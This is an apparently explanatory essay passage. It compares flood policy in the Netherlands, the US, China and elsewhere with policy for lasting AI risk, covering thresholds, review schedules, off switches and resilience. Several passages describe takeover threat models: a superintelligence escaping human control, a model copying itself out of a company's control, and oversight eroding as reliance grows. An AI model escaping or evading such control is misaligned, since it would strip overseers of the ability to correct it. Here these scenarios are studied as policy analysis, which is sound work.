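Resilience could take over from prevention in one region, the Meuse valley in Limburg, where the high water of 1993 did the most damage. The ministry recalculated what would happen if the dikes there failed. It found no reason to change the standard for at least 22 of the 46 stretches. It is considering a change for the others, and along many of those it sees no realistic chance that a flood would kill anyone.

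That raises the question of whether these places have a flood safety problem at all. Flood safety "is not the same as dry feet", as Tieman puts it. Dutch policy distinguishes it from *wateroverlast*, or nuisance flooding, which can do considerable damage but is very unlikely to kill anyone. Other authorities are responsible for nuisance flooding, and the layers beyond prevention play a larger part in managing it.

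If the ministry decides that a dike in Limburg should no longer be a primary defence, the national standard will no longer cover the people behind it. They would depend more on local construction, flood warnings and recovery. This may be sensible where a dike protects only a few fields, but a family with a metre of water in the kitchen would not consider the flood a "nuisance" or take much comfort in the savings to the national dike programme.

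Tieman promised to settle the matter with the local authorities. The ministry intends to put the new criteria for primary defences in the national water programme for 2028 to 2033, whose draft is due on 21 December.

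## What did other countries do, and how did it turn out?

After a near-disaster, the Netherlands first strengthened its dikes and later widened its rivers, and prevention remained its priority throughout. Other governments have also made room for water, often after floods that killed hundreds or thousands of people. None of the countries compared here gave up its levees, and several struggled to keep the land they had set aside free for the next flood.

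### Levees only on the Mississippi

For almost fifty years before 1927, the Mississippi River Commission, a federal body, relied on levees alone. Its engineers believed that a confined river would also scour its bed deeper. *Divine Providence*, by the commission's own historian (Camillo, 2012), recounts that they rejected spillways and reservoirs and built the levees higher whenever a flood overwhelmed them.

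Large floods used to escape through a low gap in the river bank in Missouri, which took up to 8,500 cubic metres a second out of the main channel. Levee builders closed the gap in 1909. Cairo, an Illinois town where the Ohio joins the Mississippi, then had record water levels in 1912, 1913 and 1927. Each time, a levee broke on other people's land and relieved the town, much as the Beerse Overlaat had relieved Gelderland.

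The Mississippi flood of 1927 broke levees in at least 120 places and covered 68,000 square kilometres, more than one and a half times the area of the Netherlands. About 700,000 people had to leave their homes. Estimates of the death toll range from 150 to 500, or up to 1,000 with indirect deaths such as starvation. Losses may have reached $1 billion, when the federal budget rarely exceeded $3 billion.

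Congress passed a new flood law in May 1928 after considering two plans. Both included floodways, strips of land between levees that engineers flood on purpose to lower the river. The commission's plan cost $774 million, including $91 million for owners of land in the floodways. Major General Edgar Jadwin, head of the US Army Corps of Engineers, wanted to leave that money out. His rival plan cost $296 million, which suited President Coolidge's thrifty government.

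The commission's president, Charles Potter, had argued that the state could not run floodways across people's land without paying them. Jadwin replaced Potter, and a board of Jadwin and two former colleagues approved the cheaper plan within 60 days. Some change of policy was almost certain after the flood, but the plan was chosen largely on price.

### A floodway fills with farms

The floodway opposite Cairo runs from Birds Point to New Madrid in Missouri and covers about 530 square kilometres. At full capacity it takes 15,600 cubic metres a second, nearly as much as the design discharge of the Rhine. Jadwin planned to lower part of the existing levee so that a very high river would break through by itself, about once every ten years.

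The government eventually paid the landowners an average of $22.34 an acre for a flowage easement, a permanent right to flood their land. Land there sold for $50 to $150 an acre, so owners received roughly 15% to 45% of its value. The purchases took until 1942.

The first use of the floodway, in January 1937, went badly. A judge had ruled that the government must buy all the easements before it lowered the levee, so the levee was still at its old height. Engineers tried to breach it with picks and shovels, then with dynamite. Some residents took up arms to stop them, and the governor of Missouri called out the National Guard. The engineer in charge calculated that the floodway lowered the peak at Cairo by about 1.1 metres, but critics pointed out that the water had dropped only 12 centimetres at the time.

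Edward Markham, by then head of the Corps, had seen pictures of houses washing away. He concluded that no plan was satisfactory if it meant "deliberately turning floodwaters upon the homes and property of people", even if the government had paid for the right to flood them.

The government kept the floodway but made it harder to use. By 1986 the commission had raised the low part of the levee by about 1.7 metres. It expected the higher levee and new reservoirs on the Ohio's tributaries to reduce use of the floodway from once in 17 years to once in 80. Meanwhile, the levee effect had occurred even on this land, which the government had bought the right to flood. Farmers had cleared the woods that once covered half of the floodway, and the commission estimated in the 1950s that nearly 10,000 people lived there.

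In 1990 the Corps considered buying the land outright and leasing it back to farmers at their own risk. That would have cost more than $200 million, and the Corps decided it was not worth the money.

### Birds Point in 2011

In spring 2011, heavy rain and melting snow sent flood peaks down the Ohio and the upper Mississippi at the same time. Late on 2 May, when the water at Cairo had reached a record height, Major General Michael Walsh, the commission's president, had the levee at Birds Point blown up. The river near Cairo fell nearly 15 centimetres in the first hour (USGS, *New Madrid Floodway before and after breach*).

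The Corps also opened two floodways further south. Nobody died, and the flood covered 25,500 square kilometres, compared with 68,000 in 1927. The two floods differed in size, and nobody knows exactly how they would compare on the same river, but the newer defences clearly did much better.

Camillo estimates that the levees, floodways and other works prevented $110.6 billion of damage. A Corps report a year later put the figure at $234 billion, against $2.8 billion of actual damage, according to KRCU's *More Than $2.8B In Damages From 2011 Flood* (2013). The estimate more than doubled in a year, so it depends heavily on its assumptions. Both figures cover the whole river system, so neither is evidence of whether blowing up one levee was worthwhile.

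Economists at the University of Missouri put the crop losses in the floodway at $85 million and the total economic loss for that year at $156.7 million, as reported in the Southeast Missourian (2011). Ken Olson, a soil scientist, estimated that restoring the area would cost more than $51 million (*Restoration and recommendations for flood-damaged bottomlands* (2013)). The two totals add up to about $208 million, with some crops counted twice. A Corps spokesman told the Southeast Missourian (2012) that a levee break in an unexpected place could easily have caused $1 billion of damage. On these rough figures, opening the floodway was worth the cost if it lowered the chance of such a break by at least 21 percentage points.

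That seems plausible, because water stood near the top of the levees for long distances. But the $1 billion figure comes from the agency that had to defend the decision. Jo Ann Emerson, the area's representative in Congress, thought the Corps "jumped the gun" and should have let the river overflow the levee naturally.

### Who paid for the planned flood

An agronomist quoted by Insurance Journal (2011) estimated that farmers replanted up to 95% of the land the same year. The village of Pinhook did not recover. Its 30 residents had left safely, but the water destroyed their homes, and the owners of 21 properties accepted a federal buyout of $1.17 million in total, about $56,000 per property.

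The Southeast Missourian reported that 629 households in the two flooded counties received $5.2 million in federal emergency aid, an average of about $8,300 each. The federal government also paid to repair roads and clear drainage ditches.

A group of landowners sued for more, arguing that the government had taken their property without just compensation and broken its contracts, according to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Order Following Arkansas Game* (2013). About 20,000 acres of the floodway had no easement because the government maintained that this land would have flooded anyway.

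The court dismissed the owners' claim that the government had taken their property, then reinstated it after the Supreme Court ruled in another case that temporary flooding can count as a taking. The claim was still undecided in 2017, according to Midpage's *Big Oak Farms, Inc. v. United States* (2017). The owners had to prove how much extra water the floodway had put on each piece of land. The government could still avoid paying an owner if it proved that the flood works as a whole had done that owner more good than harm.

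The government had a reasonable case for paying little where it held an easement. Anyone who bought floodway land after 1942 could have known about the risk and offered a lower price. That argument is weaker for people who rented homes there and does not apply to people outside the floodway whom the water also harmed.

In 2019 the Corps opened the Bonnet Carré spillway, which protects New Orleans, for a total of 123 days, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams. Louisiana put the loss of oysters on privately leased beds at nearly $122 million. Oyster growers in the Gulf of Mexico sued, but the court dismissed their claims and an appeals court upheld the dismissal, National Fisherman reports. They had no more success than the farmers, even though Congress had never bought a right to flood the oyster beds.

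Emerson and both of Missouri's senators pressed for the Birds Point levee to be rebuilt to its former height, and the Corps finished rebuilding it in 2012. Olson recommended turning some of the lowest farmland into wetland or park, partly because he expected more frequent floods to make repairs more expensive. He considered it politically impossible to end farming in the whole floodway and did not propose it.

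### The flood of 1993 and the Galloway report

The great Midwestern flood of 1993 cost about $13 billion, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Less talk, more action*. The White House appointed the Interagency Floodplain Management Review Committee, led by Brigadier General Gerald Galloway, to examine the flood's causes and recommend changes. *Sharing the Challenge* (1994), which became known as the Galloway report, urged citizens and every level of government to take responsibility for managing flood plains.

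Congress reformed flood insurance in 1994, but other changes came slowly. Six months after the report, Plasencia, who represented the country's floodplain managers, wrote in *Sharing the Challenge*, an article named after the report, that some people were "beginning to wonder if any significant change will occur". Much later, Galloway also called progress slow in Government Technology's *Flood Management Expert Gerry Galloway Discusses Future of Flood Control Strategies*. Looking back after 25 years, a writer for the Environmental Defense Fund found that many of the lessons from 1993 still applied.

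All three wanted more reform and may have underrated what did change. Still, an expensive flood and a well-regarded report were evidently not enough to produce anything like the 1928 act. One reason may be that the act gave a single agency a list of things to build, while the Galloway report called for thousands of local governments and millions of property owners to change their behavior, which no single agency could do for them.

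### China gives farmland back to the lakes

China's 1998 floods killed 4,150 people and caused $70 billion of damage in 2015 prices. *Rethinking the 1998 China floods to prepare for a nonstationary future* (Du, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes how farmers had turned lakes and wetlands along the Yangtze into polders. The area of lakes connected to the river had shrunk from about 17,200 square kilometres in the 1950s to 6,000, which raised the flood level by roughly a metre.

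Between 1998 and 2002, the Chinese government removed 1,461 polders in the Yangtze basin and moved 2.4 million people. This added 2,900 square kilometres of water and room for 13 billion cubic metres of floodwater, about fifty times the storage needed in the earlier Rhine example, which the Dutch cabinet had dropped. The Chinese government worked from the top down and did not have to win residents over in the way the Dutch government did.

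Only some polders became lakes again. *Agricultural flood resistance enhanced after returning farmlands to lakes* (2024) distinguishes several kinds, including "double restoration" polders, where people moved out and farming ended to make room for water. In "single restoration" polders, people moved out but could still farm in years without a large flood. Both kinds were used when Poyang Lake flooded in 2020. Single restoration resembles the arrangement in the Overdiepse Polder, except that the Dutch farmers stayed.

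Accounts of how the displaced people fared differ. World Resources Institute's *Controlling Yangtze River Floods* concludes that their livelihoods generally improved. Water Knowledge Hub reports that the programme around Dongting Lake risked failing because officials had paid too little attention to how the farmers would earn a living. Both could be right, since the second account describes the start of the programme, and many families may have lost out even if livelihoods improved on average.

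China built levees at the same time. ADRC, a disaster research centre in Asia, lists planting trees, demolishing polders and reinforcing key levees as part of the official response to the flood. From 1998 to 2017, the country spent $294 billion on structural flood protection, and the length of river bank with well-maintained dikes grew from about 76,500 to 201,100 kilometres. Programmes to reduce runoff and erosion cost $114 billion up to 2015.

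Average deaths from floods fell from 3,909 a year in the 1990s to 1,134 in the 2010s. Yearly damage reached a new high of $41.1 billion, though it fell from 2.3% to 0.4% as a share of the economy. The restored lakes explain only part of the improvement. Levees, reservoirs and evacuation also helped, with evacuation moving an average of 9.9 million people a year out of danger in the 2010s.

The effort to keep land open also weakened. In 2015, 1.9 million people still lived in 539 polders in the main channels of the Yangtze and around its two great lakes. Across China, the population of flood plains grew by 1.1% a year between 1990 and 2015, compared with 0.4% elsewhere. Du and colleagues write that cities are reclaiming flood plains again as the memory of the 1998 floods fades.

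### England and Bangladesh

England adopted a policy called Making Space for Water in 2005, after serious floods in 1998 and 2000. The government promised to use land-use planning, wetlands and upstream storage alongside walls and embankments, but funding for these approaches has lagged. It set aside £5.2 billion for the 2021 to 2027 programme, mostly for defences, and announced a separate £200 million, about 4% as much, for local trials of other approaches.

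People in Bangladesh were living with water long before the government tried to keep it out. The rivers flood part of the country in most monsoons, and villagers have long built houses on earth mounds and planted rice that grows taller as the water rises. From the 1960s the government added embankments on the coast and along the large rivers. Settlement then grew faster behind the Jamuna embankment, but the embankment did not clearly reduce deaths in the 2017 flood.

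The large fall in deaths in Bangladesh has been on the coast. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people, another in 1991 about 140,000, and Cyclone Sidr in 2007 about 3,400. Over that period, Bangladesh trained tens of thousands of volunteers to spread warnings and built many raised shelters. Warnings and shelters cannot explain the whole fall, because the storms differed in strength and landfall, and part of Sidr's force fell on mangrove forest. Even so, Bangladesh is the best example here of resilience saving lives where prevention was too weak to keep out the sea. Survivors of Sidr still lost a great deal, since shelters could not protect houses or crops.

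### July 2021

In July 2021 the same rainstorm hit western Germany, eastern Belgium and Dutch Limburg. It killed 184 people in Germany and about 40 in Belgium, but nobody in the Netherlands. Making room for rivers was not the main reason for the difference, though some people have taken it as proof that the approach works.

About 135 of the German victims died in the valley of the Ahr, a small, steep tributary of the Rhine. Meteorologists had forecast extreme rain, but the district did not order an evacuation until late in the evening, after the flood had struck villages upstream. In Belgium most of the deaths were along the Vesdre, another steep river. More rain fell in Germany and Belgium than in Limburg, and the rivers there run faster, as TU Delft's *High water Limburg summer 2021 more drastic than river floods* points out. People beside the Ahr had much less time to escape than people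 beside the Dutch Meuse.

Dutch forecasts were not very good either. Strijker, Asselman and colleagues found in *The 2021 flood event in the Dutch Meuse and tributaries* (2023) that the first official flood message came 36 hours before the Meuse peaked near the Belgian border. That evening, forecasters expected a peak of about 2,600 cubic metres a second, with a 90% range of 1,900 to 2,900. The river reached 3,310, the highest flow ever measured there. Some computer forecasts had pointed to extreme rain as early as 11 July, but forecasters did not publish a warning based on them.

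The authorities still had time for sandbags and evacuations, which Kolen et al. (2024) describe. The main defences on the Meuse held, though a few minor ones broke, according to *Performance of flood defences in the Netherlands during the 2021 summer floods*.

The Meuse had just been widened under its own programme. According to Dutch Water Sector, the programme cost €700 million and was intended to handle 3,250 cubic metres a second, slightly less than the peak flow in 2021. The table compares peak water levels in 2021 with those in 1993, when the peak flow at the border was about 270 cubic metres a second lower.

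| Place | Distance along the Dutch Meuse | Peak level in 2021 compared with 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Eijsden | 3 km | 19 cm higher |
| Borgharen | 16 km | 67 cm lower |
| Maaseik | 53 km | 67 cm higher |
| Well | 132 km | 14 cm higher |
| Lith | 203 km | 53 cm lower |

The low water level at Lith during the 2021 flood is poor evidence that widening the river worked. The flood was unusually short, so its peak flattened as it moved downstream and the water spread into lakes and flood plains. Strijker and colleagues estimate that this flattening alone lowered the river by up to a metre in the lower reaches.

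Borgharen is a better test because it lies only about five kilometres below the gauge that measured the record flow, so the peak had little distance to flatten out. More water passed than in 1993, but the river stood much lower, most likely because it had been widened. The higher levels at Eijsden, Maaseik and Well remain unexplained. Strijker and colleagues conclude that the widening helped but do not give a separate figure for its effect.

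The programme also did some harm, because widening only parts of a river can make the remaining narrow parts more dangerous. Engineers had widened the river above and below a short stretch near the Belgian border but had hardly touched the stretch itself. Water ran through it even faster than before the programme, at up to four or five metres a second in places. The flood gouged at least 22 deep holes in the river bed there and wrecked a ferry landing.

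Wider channels on the Meuse could not protect the towns on its tributaries, where most of the 2021 flooding occurred. Wageningen University reports that the water damaged 2,300 homes in Valkenburg, on the Geul. These small rivers had hardly any flood defences, and the safety standard for most towns in southern Limburg allowed a 1 in 25 chance of flooding each year. Total damage in Limburg was higher than in 1993 or 1995, according to TU Delft's *High water in Limburg during the summer 2021 was more drastic* (2021).

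### Disaster, near miss or cost

The Dutch began changing their policy after a near miss, but the United States and China changed theirs faster after the disasters of 1927 and 1998. The American flood law took about a year and China's removal of polders about four, while the Dutch took twelve years to start building their main widening programme. Disaster did not always lead to reform, as the aftermath of the 1993 flood shows. Cost usually determined how much land governments gave over to floodwater. Congress chose the cheaper plan in 1928, and in 1990 the Corps declined to buy the floodway, although the price was roughly equal to the cost of a single flood there in 2011.

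The Dutch practice of building dikes while also making room for water seems to extend well beyond the Netherlands. The United States and China both did this on a far larger scale, and English policy now combines the two approaches.

Planned floods mostly affected farmers, because a lost harvest costs less than a flooded town. That reasoning holds only while the land stays farmland. Each new house in a floodway makes it harder to decide to flood it again, and the long dry intervals between floods give people plenty of time to build. The Dutch have reserved land along their rivers to try to prevent this, but the reservations are too recent to have withstood several generations of pressure from builders.

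After floods in 2013, the Canadian province of Alberta bought damaged houses and considered making room for its rivers, but it later reversed course. Floris van Ogtrop, who worked on the early stages of Room for the River, writes in an article for the University of Sydney that the province built new defences, declared the area safe and then began auctioning the houses back to homeowners.

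## What would flood policy suggest for AI risk that never ends?

Dutch flood policy treats flooding as a permanent hazard. Researchers disagree about whether AI risk is also permanent. Some expect the period of acute risk to end within decades, in either safety or extinction. Others expect that governments will have to manage the risk for as long as the technology exists.

### Will the danger end?

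The philosopher Toby Ord makes the best-known case that the danger can end in the 2020 book *The Precipice*. An existential risk is one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, for instance through extinction or a collapse with no recovery. Ord's goal is "existential security", described as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low" (quoted in the forum post *What is existential security*). Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that the present is probably the most dangerous period humanity will ever encounter.

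A low risk of existential catastrophe does not protect humanity indefinitely unless it keeps falling. At a steady 1% per century, Ord calculates, humanity would last 100 centuries on average. If each century's risk were a tenth lower than the last (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe would be better than 90%. A risk of 1% per century is about 1 in 10,000 a year, the same figure the Delta Commission chose for water levels on the central Dutch coast. A country can live with that risk of flooding indefinitely because it can rebuild afterwards.

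Ord gives two reasons why the risk could keep falling without ever-increasing effort. Some measures, such as institutions that investigate and manage these risks, reduce risk for many centuries at once. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies left to invent. Even so, people would have to maintain those institutions permanently for Ord's safe period to last.

Solving alignment, which means getting AI systems to act on the goals and intentions of the people who operate them, would be a quicker way out of permanent AI risk. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that people with aligned systems much smarter than themselves could overcome most of the political problems that now look permanent, and expected "a highly pivotal period of at most a few decades".

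That was a reply to the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper, who calls AI safety a "neverending, unsexy struggle". Casper argues that powerful technologies have consistently spread, and that once many people control advanced AI, some of them will be malicious or reckless. Perfectly aligned systems would obey those people too. Nuclear engineers have more or less solved the alignment problem for bombs, which detonate when their owners want them to and not otherwise, but the danger of nuclear war remains because of institutions.

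*ASI existential risk*, an essay on artificial superintelligence, describes a scenario in which a member of a doomsday cult asks such a system for a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. Developers have had some success in training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but the danger would last as long as anyone could build or steal a system that did not refuse.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who also replied to Casper, thinks superintelligence will probably cause human extinction. To avoid that, people would have to either never build it, or find adequate safety practices and make sure everyone follows them. Never building it would also require permanent management, since a ban would have to hold every year. Byrnes doubts it would, because "forever is a very long time".

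The danger from nuclear weapons has lasted some eighty years, which is good evidence for Casper's view. But this doesn't answer the commenter well, because a very capable AI, unlike a bomb, might help people negotiate. Nothing so far settles the disagreement.

Governments can act without settling how long AI risk will last. In the invented polder used to explain van Dantzig's rule, it was best to raise the dike by 0.33 metres for a hazard lasting ten years and by 0.90 metres for a permanent one. If the two are equally likely, it is best to raise it by 0.73 metres. Even a good chance that the danger will end soon therefore justifies only a modest cut in lasting protection.

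### What a permanent hazard makes worth buying

If AI risk is permanent, the choice between prevention and resilience depends on how long each measure keeps working. Prevention will fail sooner or later against a hazard that never ends, but that alone does not mean a society should concentrate on resilience, because there are also more disasters to prevent over the extra years.

Suppose a measure saves €1 million of damage in its first year and then becomes obsolete at a rate of *d* a year. At a discount rate of *δ*, its value over *T* years, in millions of euros, is

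(1 − exp(−(δ + d)T))/(δ + d).

The table uses a discount rate of 2%.

| How fast the measure becomes obsolete | Value if the hazard lasts 10 years | Value if it lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Never | €9.1 million | €50 million |
| 10% a year | €5.8 million | €8.3 million |
| 50% a year | €1.9 million | €1.9 million |

The longer a hazard lasts, the more a lasting measure is worth, but the value of a measure that soon becomes obsolete hardly changes. This is true whether the measure prevents disasters or limits their harm. A law requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders could prevent attacks through many generations of AI models, while a filter against one trick for getting round a chatbot's safeguards may be useless within a year. Hospital backup power limits harm for decades, but training staff to recognise this year's fake videos does not.

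A risk's permanence is not enough reason to favour resilience over prevention. If a catastrophe would leave nobody to recover, only prevention can help.

### The case for resilience

Advocates of resilience to AI mostly rely on other arguments. The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that accidents are unavoidable. The argument comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that failures in complex, tightly connected systems combine in ways nobody can foresee. Companies are now adding AI agents (programs that act on their own) to such systems, so Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" to become a lasting feature of the world.

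Jackson also presents resilience as a way to compete. In one illustration, a country gets advanced AI later than its rival but suffers 5% lower costs from accidents and misuse. If AI brings each country €100 billion a year in benefits and costs the leader €98 billion, the leader gains €2 billion a year and the follower €6.9 billion. A follower that starts ten years late would then overtake the leader in total gains about four years after it starts. If AI cost the leader only €20 billion a year, catching up would take about 800 years. The advantage is large only if AI does nearly as much harm as good, and Jackson accepts that resilience matters less in milder futures.

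In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton say they expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and to stay under human control. They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download. They argue that enforcement would have to become ever harsher, because the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. If everyone relied on a few approved models, a flaw in one would also expose all the services built on it.

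Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 sequel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, estimates that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. It cites computer security as a precedent. When worms began to spread through the internet, defenders paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and repaired software faster, rather than restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

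*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Most policy for advanced AI deals with development and diffusion, and the paper calls for more work on the later stages. For example, if a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick staff into giving up passwords, a company can make its staff's addresses harder to find, train people to recognise such emails, or limit what a thief could do with stolen files. The paper compares this approach to climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and adapt to warming, and cites an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

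Much of what these writers call resilience or adaptation would count as prevention in flood policy. Repairing software is prevention because it lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, whereas backup systems limit the harm after one does. People often mislabel river widening as adaptation in the same way. The dispute between resilience and nonproliferation is therefore partly about where harm should be prevented and who should prevent it.

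Resilience also needs many people to act. Kapoor and Narayanan think the United States government has neglected resilience because it requires new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by decree. The Galloway report's recommendations for American flood plains faced a similar problem.

Evidence that these measures work is still scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested. Dutch water boards can count the kilometres of dike that fall below standard, but researchers are still working out how to measure that resilience. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) begins by defining the outcome that matters and the capacities that might influence it.

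### A first failure that could be the last

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the opposing case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures. But if a superintelligence escaped human control, they argue, it could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the failure. Safety methods would therefore, in their view, have to work at the first attempt, on a system more capable than any that researchers had tested them on. They want governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

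If they are right about the danger, backup power and accident reports cannot replace prevention. Some advocates of resilience partly agree. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI companies plan too little for failure, but accepts that prevention is still the better investment against existential risk. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harm could become irreversible if society responds too late. The incidents Jackson has in mind cost up to billions of dollars each, well short of a global catastrophe.

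Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more fundamentally, because they think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. Still, they sort their proposals by what would happen if they were wrong. Three of their four groups, which include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government, are "no regret" policies that would help in any future. The fourth includes open releases of models and more competition, which they concede could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing this group cautiously and being ready to change course.

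The two sides could therefore agree on a good deal of spending. They mainly disagree about releasing models, which one side thinks will strengthen defences and the other thinks will create an irreversible danger. This disagreement resembles the Dutch division between prevention for deadly floods and resilience for cloudbursts and droughts. The Dutch have a reasonable idea of which hazards belong in which group, but AI researchers do not yet agree on whether AI poses any risks of the deadliest kind.

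### Standards and reviews

Nobody seems to have compared flood policy with AI policy in detail. Jackson likens AI incidents to fires, Mengesha draws on nuclear safety and pandemics, and Kapoor and Narayanan end their sequel with the image of a dam breaking. In a case study for the engineering safety programme Engineering X, Judge presents Dutch flood protection as an example of adaptive regulation in general. Any lessons for AI therefore have to be drawn from two separate literatures.

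Dutch law requires the strongest dikes where a flood would do the most harm. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) similarly argues that people should need less evidence to take an AI risk seriously when the possible damage is greater. Some companies already work this way. According to Mengesha, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each require stronger safeguards once a model's dangerous abilities pass a set threshold.

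It is hard to check whether a safeguard is strong enough. Dutch engineers can estimate how much an extra metre of dike lowers the flood probability because they have a century of water-level records. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI has no comparable record of past events, and that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The company thresholds therefore refer to what a model can do in tests and leave out the chance of a disaster. Dutch standards before 2017 had a similar weakness, since they referred to water levels instead of flood probabilities.

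A standard can also be too weak to help. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In this model, weak regulation can backfire, while suitable standards for both companies improve safety and performance. The result is theoretical, but it fits what happened in 1925, when the district at Overasselt could leave its dike weak, and its neighbours were flooded too.

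Reviews on a fixed schedule are easier to copy. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends borrowing adaptive management from environmental policy, and *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) calls for rules that develop along with the technology. The first paper lists ways existing AI rules allow for revision. The United States' voluntary risk management framework, for example, is labeled a "living document". But officials who may revise a document at any time may also leave it unchanged. The Dutch law is stronger because the cabinet must answer the delta commissioner every year. An AI equivalent would have an independent commissioner review the safety thresholds on a set date and require the government to answer the commissioner's advice in public.

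The six years between full Dutch reviews would be far too long for AI. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training the language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and a company's claim two years later that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling at that rate, they would fall a thousandfold in six years, to about $4,600. Even with yearly reviews, they would fall by about two-thirds between reviews.

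### Triggers and room for later options

Planners need triggers between reviews, like those in an adaptation pathway. AI companies' thresholds are triggers of a kind, but Mengesha objects that they cover only what each company will do on its own. In a crisis, companies, cloud providers, grid operators and governments might be discussing their plans with each other for the first time.

Mengesha proposes a public register to avoid this. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control. Each organisation would then file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and how much money it had set aside. The authority running the register would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if the conditions they had named arose and they failed to act.

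Such plans depend on knowing roughly where the danger begins. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much was enough, even among those who wanted it to succeed. Competition can also weaken a trigger. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy proposals would let a developer lower its required safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without those safeguards.

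The time needed to respond is another problem, as it is with storm surge barriers. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* suggests making the most of "adaptation buffers", which *Helen Toner*, a podcast page from The Cognitive Revolution, explains are the periods between the first demonstration of an ability and its spread to the public. Suppose criminals get a new hacking ability six months after a company first demonstrates it, and hospitals need 18 months to replace their vulnerable computers. If the demonstration is the trigger for replacing them, hospitals will finish a year after criminals get the ability. To finish in time, they would have to start on an earlier sign, such as partial success in tests, and accept some false alarms.

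Keeping land free for the rivers also has AI counterparts. Jackson recommends that power grids and other vital services keep older or manual ways of operating, so they can run without AI if it becomes untrustworthy. Data centres could be built so that an operator can shut down one customer's dangerous system without switching off everyone else's. *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety* (Maharaj, 2025) proposes AI-free safe zones, off switches and ways for people to communicate without AI. A developer also keeps its options open by not publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because it cannot recall them once they are published.

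These options cost money even if nobody ever uses them. If a hospital spends €1 million a year to keep manual procedures ready, and those procedures would save €50 million in a major AI failure, the spending pays for itself when the yearly chance of such a failure is above 2%. An unused option can also become harder to use, as the floodway at Birds Point did once thousands of people lived there. An off switch would likewise be hard to use once hospitals, banks and the power grid all depended on the system it shuts down.

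### Do safeguards encourage heavier reliance?

Higher dikes can make a rare failure worse because the water that comes through is deeper and more has been built behind them. AI safeguards could have counterparts to both effects.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make an argument like the one about deeper water. They imagine a rock climber, certain to fall, who asks a friend for chalk when she is four feet up. The friend should refuse, because the chalk would only help her fall from higher. In the same way, a safety measure that delays the first serious AI failure may mean that a more powerful system fails. They do not object to all safety measures, such as sterilising surgical instruments, which does not make the instruments more dangerous over time.

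Suppose failure has a constant yearly chance *p*, and the damage it would do grows at a yearly rate *g* that is smaller than *p*. The expected damage at the first failure is then p/(p − g) times the damage a failure would do today. If *g* is 5%, cutting *p* from 10% to 6% raises the expected damage from twice today's level to six times.

But that counts only the first failure. If society survives each failure, the same cut lowers the total expected damage over any period by 40%. This is also why the Dutch were right to raise dikes that would one day fail. Cappelen and colleagues' argument is most worrying if society would survive an early failure but not a later one, and would learn enough from the early one to avoid the later one. Floods give mixed evidence on such learning, because the Dutch changed course after a near miss but American policy changed little after the 1993 floods.

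Cappelen and colleagues doubt the reply that safety could improve faster than the danger grows, because safety always depends on fallible people at some point and becomes harder to improve as it nears perfection. They are equally sceptical of relying on resilience, which in the climbing analogy means softening the fall.

Relying more heavily on AI is like building more behind a dike. Bernardi and colleagues describe how this reliance could reinforce itself. Organisations might hand more decisions to AI because it seems better on average, until people can no longer check its work and need other AI systems to audit it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The AI Safety Paradox* warns that making each AI agent safe may give developers a false sense of security about the larger system the agents work in.

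These mechanisms are plausible, but they are not yet evidence that safeguards cause the reliance. Jackson cites a survey of companies using AI in which almost a quarter made at least moderate use of agents, while only one in five had a mature way of governing them. Companies may be adopting agents quickly whether or not they have safeguards. The levee studies suggest a better test. Researchers could compare companies that adopt a certified safeguard with similar companies that do not, and see whether the adopters give agents wider permissions, remove human approval or let manual procedures lapse.

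If a safeguard led people to use AI more, that alone would not mean it had backfired. People would gain from the added use, as they do from the development that levees encourage, and a safeguard that made failure a tenth as likely would do net harm only if it also made the damage from a failure more than ten times as large. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if governments rely on nonproliferation, the damage will be greater "when the dam eventually breaks". The flood evidence supports their claim that rare disasters will be larger, but it does not show that the protection was a mistake.

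## Where does the comparison between floods and AI break down?

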